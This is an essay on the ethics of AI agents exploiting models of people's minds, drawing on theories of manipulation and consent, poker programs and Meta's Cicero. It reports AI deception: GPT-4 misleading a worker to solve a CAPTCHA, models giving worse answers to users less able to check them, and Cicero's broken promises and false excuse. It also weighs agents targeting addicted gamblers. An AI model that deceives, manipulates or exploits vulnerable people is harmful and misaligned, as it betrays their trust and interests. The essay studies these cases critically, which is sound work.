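# When it is legitimate for an AI agent to exploit its model of a human's mind

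## What it means to model a mind and to exploit the model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People rely on it when they teach, comfort, bargain and deceive. AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, now do something comparable. They estimate what a person believes, wants or is about to do, and use that estimate to choose their next move or message. This can help a tutor find where a pupil goes wrong in long division or a seller find the highest price a buyer will pay. Both uses rely on the same skill, so we need other grounds for judging which uses are legitimate. Philosophers have discussed such grounds in work on manipulation and consent, mostly with humans in mind.

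An opponent model is an agent's estimate, built from data or observation, of how a particular other party will act. A user model is the same kind of estimate about the person an assistant, tutor or companion serves. Neither has to represent beliefs or desires. A poker program's opponent model may be just a record of how often a player folds.

### The modelling loop

Modelling another person is usually a loop of observing, inferring, predicting and responding. Suppose Ana wants to give away her Saturday shift at a warehouse. She has noticed that her colleague Ben skips staff lunches and has twice asked the manager about overtime. She infers that he wants extra money and believes no overtime is available this month. She predicts an 80 per cent chance that he would take the shift, and a 10 per cent chance that Cleo, who has a football season ticket, would. Ana asks Ben, who declines because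 his mother is visiting. She now infers that he wants money but won't give up time with his family for it, so next time she will offer him a different weekend.

The step from prediction to response has a simple mathematical form. For each action *a*, add up the value *U* of every possible reaction *r*, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to it:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*r* | *a*, model) × U(*r*)

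The best response is the action with the highest total. If a free Saturday is worth 10 to Ana and an awkward refusal is worth −1, asking Ben is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, and asking Cleo is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. This sum doesn't include Ben's welfare, which affects Ana's choice only by changing what he is likely to do, unless she cares about him and adds a term for it. The same holds for a program, except that its developers choose *U*, directly or through training.

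Having a model of someone, acting on it, and acting on it against that person's interests are three separate things. Suppose Ana knows that Ben is short of money. If she does nothing about it, her knowledge raises at most a question of privacy. If she offers him an overtime shift because he needs the money, they both gain. If she guesses that he is too worried to refuse, she may give him the shift and keep the overtime premium for herself. In the neutral sense common in game theory, exploiting a model means choosing an action because of something one has inferred about a person's mind, in order to get an outcome one would not otherwise get. Ana exploits her model of Ben in both the second and third cases, but she harms him only in the third.

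Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, applied this distinction to large language models. A user who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how tax works, and a model that can infer which will give a better answer. It can also match an explanation to what the user already knows, or soften its tone for someone in distress. Street lists risks that come from misreading the user, as when an assistant takes a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign and sends the letter, and others that come from reading the user accurately. Researchers had already found models giving less accurate answers to users who seemed less able to check them. GPT-4 had persuaded a human worker that it was a person with impaired vision to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. A model that predicts what will please can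 also reinforce a voter's bias when the voter's longer-term aim is to pick the best candidate, and one that appears to understand may draw out more private information than the user meant to give.

Better inference therefore reduces the errors but also makes the deceptions more effective. Street adds that a good system should sometimes block a goal it has correctly inferred, such as a wish to hurt someone. The paper describes possibilities but does not measure them, and Street calls for experiments on whether language models adapt their answers to a user's inferred state of mind.

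### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion works through relevant evidence and reasons that the listener can examine, as when Ana shows Ben the overtime rate and lets him decide whether it is worth giving up his Saturday. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Ana would deceive Ben if she told him the shift paid double, knowing it did not. Coercion uses a threat or penalty so severe that nobody could reasonably expect the person to resist, as when Ana says she will get Ben sacked unless he takes the shift.

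Manipulation is harder to define, but a serviceable definition is influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. For example, Ana might bring up Ben's rent just before she asks, so that he worries about it and forgets his mother's visit. Everything she says about the rent may be true. Researchers who want to measure manipulation by AI, as a team at Google DeepMind has tried to do, have to separate it from ordinary persuasion. They can't simply count all influence that is neither good argument nor threat, because that would include dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulation.

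### Where the accounts of manipulation disagree

According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), most theories treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and some philosophers doubt that any definition fits every case. Four accounts are most relevant to machines.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as films portray them. Taken literally, it excludes guilt trips and peer pressure, which their targets notice and think about. If it is broadened to cover every non-rational influence, it also includes graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to the Golden Rule. In later versions, the manipulator need not bypass a person's reasoning at all. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit our capacity to respond to reasons in order to make us respond badly.

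Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator adjusts in the victim. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This covers Iago, who uses insinuation and red herrings on Othello more than outright lies. It also covers a man who sulks about dinner when it is his partner's turn to choose the restaurant, because he wants her to give his preference more weight than she should. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit less well, since the target may give in without any faulty belief or feeling. Noggle has since widened the account to include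 the mistake of giving in against one's own better judgement.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Many people are uneasy about online targeting because it is hidden in this way. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk objects that under this definition, influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether a salesman has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer was. He fears that lawmakers would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

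Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, which he later calls indifferent influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator may still plan carefully, and may even believe that the person has excellent reasons. Klenk does not treat manipulation in this sense as wrong by definition, and suspects that parents of young children permissibly manipulate them every day.

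These accounts differ on a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels. Mike has not manipulated her on the hidden-influence view, because he pressures her openly. He has not manipulated her on Noggle's original account either, because the standard for her guilt is the manipulator's own, and Mike considers it fitting. Other philosophers in the same tradition judge guilt by what the situation warrants, so they could say he manipulated her if her guilt is excessive. His pressure counts as manipulation on the loose version of bypassing but not on the strict one, since Janice deliberates and her guilt enters into her deliberation.

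Klenk counts the case as manipulation, which requires that Mike did not care whether his words showed Janice a reason to stay at home. But he may have cared. Her parents' fear is a kind of reason to stay, and if Mike spoke up to make her see it, he was not indifferent.

The choice between accounts has practical consequences. A label telling readers that a message is designed to sway them would greatly reduce hidden influence, but it would do nothing to prevent a guilt trip.

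### Machines without intentions

Suppose an algorithm tests thousands of layouts, notifications and phrasings and keeps whichever ones raise sales. It may well settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human salesperson, though nobody intended them. If manipulation means bypassing reason, and that concerns only what happens in the target's deliberation, the algorithm manipulates. Renzo's version of this definition requires intentional interference, so it excludes the algorithm. The hidden-influence definition depends on what the target can notice, and as worded it includes the algorithm. Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to lead someone astray. A system with no aims cannot attempt anything, although a person may use it to manipulate others.

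Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, regards that last result as a plain failure to recognise manipulation. He interprets indifference in terms of the function of a means of influence, so it requires no intention. A "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to watch, whatever its designers had in mind. Klenk acknowledges that, on this reading, generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by nature, and the word would then no longer distinguish its legitimate uses from the others. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced had its aim been to reveal reasons to this particular user, but nobody has yet turned that test into a reliable measurement.

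The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the option of calling a system manipulative when its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This definition has a clear advantage for judging products, because it puts the duty on someone who can carry it out and can be applied without first settling whether software has intentions.

### What consent requires

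Some trickery wrongs nobody, such as a footballer's feint to mislead a defender. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the parties. Those terms are different for opponents in a football match than for a doctor and patient, and they depend largely on what the parties have consented to.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets out the view that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, provided they agree voluntarily and understand what they are authorising. Writers on medical ethics often divide consent into five elements, which the reference article *Informed Consent* lists as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that voluntariness became central to research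 ethics after the Nazi experiments, when the Nuremberg Code declared it "absolutely essential".

The scope of consent and the power to withdraw it matter especially when an agent keeps learning about someone for months. A person who lets a tutoring program record her spelling mistakes has not agreed to let it use them to sell her a more expensive subscription. She must also be able to change her mind later, easily enough that the choice is real.

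People consent expressly when they agree in words to a described treatment, as a volunteer does on joining an experiment. They can also consent by joining a practice. Poker players know that others will study their habits and bet accordingly, and they accept this by sitting down to play. They accept only what the known rules allow, which includes bluffing but not marked cards. Joining counts as consent only if the person understands the practice and could have stayed away, which is a fair assumption about a card game but a weak one about a website's terms of service. A person who doesn't know that an agent is modelling them has not consented to it in either way.

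Whether consent can make manipulation acceptable is unsettled. Klenk raises the case of someone who willingly adopts a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics because they work, but leaves open whether the manipulation is acceptable. However, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so it seems an agent cannot use its model of a user to obtain the consent that would make using the model legitimate.

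### Four questions for each case

These distinctions yield four questions to ask of any agent that acts on a model of a person.

- What had the person agreed to? This includes the kind of treatment, its limits and the way out, as well as whether they agreed expressly, by joining a practice, or not at all.
- What means did the agent use? A model of a listener can help an agent choose the true argument that bears most on that listener's situation, or the hour at which the listener is too tired to argue.
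- Whose interests did it serve? An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. The person it models may be that principal, or may be a counterpart, someone across the table whose interests it does not represent. A benefit to the person does not settle the matter, because, as Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out, influence with a good end can still use manipulative means.
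- Were the parties roughly matched? Two poker players can study each other. A company's agent may draw on millions of earlier conversations while the person facing it has only this one, and financial or emotional desperation makes people easier to pressure. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans.

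## Poker programs that profit from an opponent's mistakes

Poker is a card game in which players bet on hands that their opponents cannot see. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. Anyone can bluff by betting on a poor hand as though it were a good one.

A program can win at this game in two ways. The first is to play an equilibrium strategy, which it computes from the rules without any information about the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, this strategy guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The second way, the only one that exploits a person's mind in the sense used here, is to build an opponent model and choose whatever does best against the habits it has recorded.

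### A hand worked through

Suppose two players have put 100 in the pot and one round of betting remains. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and only the bettor knows which. The other player has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 100 or decline to bet, in which case the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the other player must call with 100 or fold.

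The equilibrium strategy is to bet every strong hand and half of the worthless ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs. A caller risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet, and at those odds calling breaks even. The bettor's average winnings, counting the pot as nobody's money yet, are the same whatever the other player does:

- if the other player always folds, 0.75 × 100 = 75
- if the other player always calls, 0.5 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = 75

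The other player's equilibrium strategy is to call half the time, which makes a bluff break even. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works out the same balance for a coin-flip game with a smaller bet, half the size of the pot. A bluff risks less there, so the other player has to call more often, two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose the other player is timid and folds to 70 per cent of bets. A bluff earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average, so bluffing with every worthless hand is profitable. A strong hand earns 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. Always betting averages 85, which is 10 better than equilibrium. But half of the bets are now bluffs, and a player who notices can start calling every time. The bettor then wins 200 with strong hands and loses 100 with worthless ones, for an average of 50, which is 25 worse than equilibrium.

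### Libratus and Pluribus

The programs that first beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, mostly avoided that risk. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus for the two-player version. In January 2017 it played four specialists at a Pittsburgh casino for 20 days and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm (2017) give the margin as 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet used as the unit of stakes.

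The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Libratus worked in three stages:

- Before the match, it grouped similar hands and bet sizes into a smaller game and played that game against itself. It kept a running "regret" for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than its actual play, and chose high-regret actions more often. Its average strategy moved towards equilibrium.
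- During a hand, usually from the third of the four betting rounds, it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail. It looked for a strategy that left the opponent no better off than the original one did, whatever cards the opponent held.
- Overnight, it took the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most that day and computed equilibrium replies to some of those its original strategy had left out.

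The overnight stage comes closest to opponent modelling, but it pooled the four players' bets and produced repairs that work against anyone. Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did no opponent exploitation, because a player who tries to exploit an opponent can be exploited in return. They acknowledge a partial exception, which is that some of the overnight replies assumed the opponent would keep using the new bet size. Libratus played those replies only against opponents who used that size most of the time.

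Pluribus, their program for six players, went further in the same direction. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, so Brown and Sandholm (2019) aimed simply to beat strong humans. Pluribus learned its basic strategy from self-play in eight days on one server, which would cost about $144 at cloud-computing prices, and improved on it by searching ahead during play. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus.

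Pluribus did not model its opponents or adapt to them. In the larger experiment, each participant kept the same alias throughout so that players could track one another's tendencies, which allowed the professionals to build a model of Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm explained that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

### Programs that learn an opponent's habits

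Opponent modelling remained the weaker approach for years. In August 2025, Ganzfried's *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* still called the method's effectiveness in games with hidden information "quite limited". In spring 2026, two research groups reported progress using transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Both used Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker with six cards and two betting rounds, for which researchers can compute the equilibrium and the best reply to any opponent.

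In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave their program a record of every earlier hand against the current opponent. They trained it against strong versions of itself, older versions, and scripted players with faults that poker players have names for. The "nit" plays only good cards, the "calling station" calls almost anything, and the "maniac" raises almost regardless of its cards. In Leduc poker, the program won about 1.1 big blinds a hand from the scripted players it had trained against, and slightly more from others it had never played. When the researchers hid the record of past hands from the same trained program, its winnings fell by about half. This is good evidence that the program was adapting to individual opponents, since nothing else about it had changed.

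*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes a program that first plays the equilibrium strategy while learning to predict its opponent's next action. Later in training it moves towards the most profitable reply, going further against more exploitable opponents. Against twelve scripted opponents, it averaged 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play would have earned from the same cards. Most of that average comes from one extreme maniac, against which it gained 0.821 a hand. Without that opponent the average gain is about 0.04, and the program did worse than equilibrium play against four of the milder opponents.

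So programs can now learn to profit from an individual's mistakes, at least when the game is tiny and the mistakes are large and consistent. Most of the scripted players never changed their habits, but a person who keeps losing to the same trick may well adapt.

### Safe exploitation

Because a model of an opponent can be wrong or outdated, researchers have studied how to exploit opponents "safely". McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed strategies whose average winnings, even in the worst case, are no more than a chosen amount, ε, below a safe value. In the worked hand the safe value is 75, and an allowance of 5 would let the bettor bluff with 60 per cent of worthless hands instead of 50. That earns an average of 77 against the timid player and 70 if the player switches to always calling.

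Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit an opponent without falling below the value of the game at all. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Their method lets a player risk only what the opponent has already given away. A "gift" is play that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy the exploiter could use, so the exploiter could have profited from it without leaving equilibrium. The program keeps a running total of gifts, starting at zero, and departs from equilibrium only when the most it could lose by doing so is no more than the total. If the opponent made mistakes to lure the program out of equilibrium, the program loses winnings it would not have had against a competent player.

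The timid player in the worked hand never makes a gift. Folding 70 per cent of the time is a mistake in the ordinary sense, but it costs the player nothing against the equilibrium bettor, who earns 75 whether the player folds or calls. Folding an unbeatable hand would be a gift, but the rules never deal this player one. The program's total from gifts therefore stays at zero, and the method never allows it to always bet, which has a worst-case cost of 25. The program gives up an easy profit because it has no earlier winnings to cover the loss if the player changes strategy.

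Nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy for full-sized poker, so Jeary and Turrini measure safety against the worst case of the approximate strategy the program already has. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly require that exploiting an opponent not make the program more vulnerable than it would otherwise have been.

Restricted Nash responses are a compromise between trusting the model and playing the equilibrium strategy. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) explains that the program imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays the best reply to the program. It then computes its own best strategy against that mixture. In the worked hand, always betting earns 85 if the model holds and 50 if it fails, so it beats the safe 75 only when 85*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 75, which means *p*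 must be above five-sevenths. Below that, the program stays at equilibrium. Larger games allow more useful compromises. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) found that, against one opponent who called far too often, setting *p* to one half captured 46 per cent of the possible gain with 6 per cent of the vulnerability.

In Li and Huang's own method, the program counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each kind of situation. It treats a habit as real only when the statistics clearly distinguish it from equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence. It computes a restricted response from this cautious model. Before playing that response, it calculates how much a perfect adversary could win against it, and discards the response if the amount exceeds a set budget. A mistaken model can reduce the program's profit,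 but it cannot push the expected loss beyond the budget.

With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc, the method gained 0.209 chips a hand over equilibrium play against 24 scripted opponents. A more cautious method, which exploited opponents only once there was proof that doing so made money, gained 0.034. A program with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169, so the method missed most of the possible profit. In one test, an opponent pretended to be weak and then took advantage of the program's response. The method lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands in three small games and found no breach of the budget. However, the check requires solving the whole game, which nobody can do for full-sized poker.

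In all of this work, "safe" means safe for the exploiter. The budget limits the program's losses but not the opponent's, so a program could meet the strictest of these standards and still ruin its opponent.

### What players accept when they sit down

A bluff is meant to make the other player believe in a strong hand that isn't there, but at equilibrium it misleads nobody who understands the game. One bet in three is a bluff, which makes calling a fair gamble, and a competent opponent can work this out. Always betting against the timid player is less innocent, because the bettor's extra profit depends on the player not realising that each fold gives up a call worth 50 on average.

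The rules of poker permit players to bluff and to read their opponents, and players accept those rules. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as pursuing a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and accepting those rules because they make the activity possible. Someone who wanted only the money in the pot would do best to look at everyone's cards, but then there would be no poker. Players have chosen hidden cards as their obstacle, and they deal with it by bluffing and reading one another. A player who wants to do this to others has to let them do the same. Some games permit more. In Diplomacy, which the AI agent Cicero plays, players may lie outright in conversation.

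C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that a game gives players a temporary goal, which they can pursue with full effort for an evening and then drop. Many want to win mainly for the sake of the struggle, and they need an opponent who tries hard to beat them. On this view, a program that finds the flaw in someone's play may be helping them. Nguyen had argued earlier, in *Competition as Cooperation* (2017), that this benefit depends on the design of the game and the social arrangements around it as well as the players' attitudes, so a hopeless mismatch may give neither side what it wanted even when both agreed to play.

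Money complicates both accounts, because a player who stops caring about winning when the game ends still owes what they lost. This hardly mattered for the professionals who faced Libratus and Pluribus. They had volunteered for a public test of a poker program, and the organisers guaranteed each of Libratus's opponents $20,000 and paid Pluribus's opponents for taking part. Their consent could hardly have been clearer. They agreed to a card game, but if business is like poker, as Albert Carr argued, the same licence would extend to commerce.

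### Where that acceptance runs out

The large online poker sites forbid bots, so people who play there have agreed to face other people. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code of Pluribus because poker is played commercially, and they judged the risk of releasing it greater than the benefit. Running an undisclosed copy of Pluribus would not exploit its opponents' minds, since the program has no model of them, but it would still wrong them by taking their money while they believed they faced a person under the site's rules. Who the opponents are matters even when they are anonymous, because players choose their tables by guessing how strong the opposition is, and a hidden program that beats professionals makes that choice worthless. Disclosure would solve most of this problem. Someone who joins a table with a labelled bot has little to complain about, even if the bot studies its opponents, as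 long as the label discloses that too.

Databases of past hands raise the question of how far back a program may study its opponents. Players expect opponents to remember what happened at the table, and many online players use software that records it. They have less reason to expect that a stranger has bought a file of everything they played last year, and some sites ban the trade or hide players' names to prevent it. Such a file gives a program a considerable advantage. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a shift in one habit from 10 to 28 per cent takes about a thousand observations, while a match of 800 hands supplies only tens for each kind of situation. A program with a bought file could have that evidence before the match starts. The practice is at least mutual if every player can consult the same records, but using a private archive looks much less like part of the game.

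Live poker players have long watched each other for "tells", such as a shaking hand, and can practise hiding their own. Libratus and Pluribus used only the cards and the bets, but a program with a camera could estimate an opponent's pulse from slight changes in skin colour, which few people can control and most would not think to hide. In a live game this would resemble using marked cards, because it would reveal what the rules are meant to conceal, through a channel the player doesn't know about. Players who agree to be watched by other people haven't agreed to this, and someone who turns on a webcam to chat during an online game has agreed to even less.

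Opponents who are addicted to gambling pose the hardest problem, because they may be unable to stop, which puts their agreement to play in doubt. One recognised sign of gambling disorder is "chasing", or returning to win back losses. A model built from betting frequencies does not distinguish someone who raises on every hand for fun from someone who does so to recover lost rent money. Both fit the "maniac" type, which yielded the largest gain for Caen and colleagues and some of the largest for Murgoci and colleagues.

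People don't usually expect a player to find out why an opponent plays badly, and refusing to play anyone who loses heavily would insult the many who choose to play despite their losses. Operators, however, can see deposits, hours of play and requests from gamblers to be barred from the site. An agent with access to these records could target the customers least able to stop playing, which would be unfair even though they had joined the game. It could also use the records to stop dealing those customers in.

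## Cicero, the Diplomacy player that was meant to be honest

The board game Diplomacy lets players mislead each other in more ways than poker, where they bluff only by betting. Diplomacy players talk privately in ordinary language, mostly about what they will do next, and they are allowed to lie. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy against people and usually beat them. Its developers described it as largely honest, but other researchers who read the transcripts disagreed.

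### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power of the early twentieth century. They compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit written orders at the same time. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from a second unit, which often belongs to another player. Players therefore make little progress unless they can persuade others to help.

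Suppose France asks England to support an attack on Belgium. England can agree, then send its fleet against the French coast instead, and France finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed. According to Meta's project page for Cicero, players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal" because no agreement is binding. Anyone who knows the rules knows this. The main penalty for breaking a promise is that the victim, and anyone the victim warns, may refuse to cooperate again.

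A program can't master Diplomacy just by playing against itself, which is largely how Libratus learned poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, describes an earlier program trained this way on a version of the game without talk. It was superhuman with two players but did poorly among several people because it had never learned how they expect an ally to behave.

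### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

The team trained Cicero on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included conversations. In its announcement, Meta (2022) divides the program's work into four steps: predicting, planning, writing and filtering.

One of Cicero's models, trained to imitate players in records of human games, estimates every player's next orders from the board and the conversation so far. It is easy to fool. In Meta's example, a player falsely writes that he is glad Cicero agreed to move its unit out of Paris. People in the records mostly write such things after a real agreement, so a model that imitates them may move the unit and leave Paris undefended.

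**Planning.** To correct this, Cicero assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to act as people usually do. A procedure called piKL looks for the mix of actions, π, that maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected score, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. λ sets how strongly the player is pulled towards human-like play. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the solution gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the player's expected score from *a*.

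Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives an 80 per cent chance that it will and a 20 per cent chance that it will attack, and attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack is 22 per cent, hardly more than the imitation model's figure. With λ at 0.05 it is 40 per cent, and with λ at 0.01 it is 97 per cent. So Cicero rates a promise as less likely to be kept when the speaker has more to gain by breaking it, without using a separate lie detector.

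In an example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will retreat, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance that England will attack, sends its own fleet to attack Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees but asks France to vacate two valuable positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

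Cicero also keeps track of who has heard what. When it plans an attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's orders on the assumption that the victim doesn't know about the plan. This is a limited form of theory of mind that covers what people know about the current turn's orders. Cicero does not consider how its words might affect a relationship later in the game.

**Writing.** The planner then gives a language model an "intent", which is a set of orders for Cicero and for the person it is addressing. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently means to give. For the person, Cicero picks the orders that would help it most among those they might plausibly give. It exploits its model of the person, in the neutral sense, to ask for the most useful favour they are likely to grant. The language model turns the intent into a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria.

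Sixteen classifiers filter nonsense out of Cicero's draft messages. A further check removes messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. Another estimates how each draft would change the recipient's behaviour and, when the stakes are high enough, rejects those that would hurt Cicero most, including drafts that would reveal an attack to its target.

### What "largely honest" meant

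Cicero's messages counted as honest, in a narrow technical sense, if they matched the orders it intended to give when it wrote them. To train the language model to write such messages, the team needed to know which orders the writer of each message in the records had intended, but those writers had sometimes lied. In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they scored each turn by how likely it made a later complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores and trained a labelling model on the rest. On a small test set, its labels included the orders the message referred to 97 per cent of the time. The team used the "truthful" data to label messages correctly, and did not remove every lie from the conversations that the language model learned to imitate.

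Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, but not always. Experts judged its unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93 per cent consistent with its plan. In another test, the filter for mismatches caught 65 per cent of them.

A larger gap could open up during a turn, because Cicero recomputed its intent whenever it sent or received a message and played the latest version at the end. It might tell England that it would support an English fleet, and intend to do so. Germany might then propose a joint attack on England that scored better. Cicero would join the attack, and nothing in its design required it to tell England. The filter against harmful messages would tend to block a warning, since a warned England could defend itself.

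Earlier promises did have some influence. Cicero chose the orders with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

where τ(*a*) is the probability of those orders according to the imitation model, which has read the conversation. Suppose this model thinks a player in Cicero's position is a hundred times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so breaking the promise costs Cicero 0.014. An average player's expected score is one-seventh, or 0.143. A gain worth a tenth of that is enough to outweigh the promise.

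The need for speed further weakened the link between Cicero's messages and its plans. In five-minute turns, Cicero ran a separate process for each conversation. A message from one player did not interrupt the processes writing to the others, so those messages could reflect a plan that was already slightly out of date.

The team argued that honesty was good strategy. Andrew Goff, a top Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Even announcing an attack to the victim did little harm, he said, because the victim couldn't tell whether to believe it.

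### The league result

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Each player's share of the score in a game was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held at the end. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent and its opponents 12.4 per cent. Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, Cicero's success lowers its opponents' average, so a fairer comparison is with an equal seven-way share of 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

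It is less clear how much Cicero's dialogue contributed to its success. In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, the researcher Jonathan Gratch questioned whether Cicero succeeded because of its dialogue rather than its planning. In the team's own data, Cicero coordinated better with other players after talking to them than its plans at the start of each turn would have allowed, but pairs of people coordinated better still.

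### The charge of deception

Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, found the phrase "largely honest and helpful" suspicious for a game that rewards betrayal, as Aron, in *AI already 'skilled' at deception; should we be worried?*, reports. He and his colleagues searched the game data that Meta had released. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar" and gave three kinds of example:

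- **Premeditated deception.** As France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- **Broken deals.** Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.
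- **A false excuse.** After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where Cicero had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The Cicero team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, before this critique appeared. The team wrote that Cicero might not follow through on a discussion "because it may change its mind", but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

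Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack before it reassured England. That sequence counts against Cicero but isn't quite conclusive. Cicero replanned after every message, so its intent could have changed from attack to defence and back within minutes. The reassurance could also have been a mismatch that the filter failed to catch. Ruling out both explanations would require knowing which orders Cicero intended when it wrote to England, which the messages alone don't show.

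If deception means deliberately causing a false belief, the promise to England is a likely but unproven case. Park and colleagues use a broader definition, the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which does not require a program to have intentions. The North Sea case fits that definition well, because England was misled, Cicero profited, and the design made such episodes predictable. The defence that the promise was sincere is also much weaker after Cicero told Germany it was ready. A person in that position would be relying on a false belief that they had created and could easily have corrected, even if they had meant the promise when they made it.

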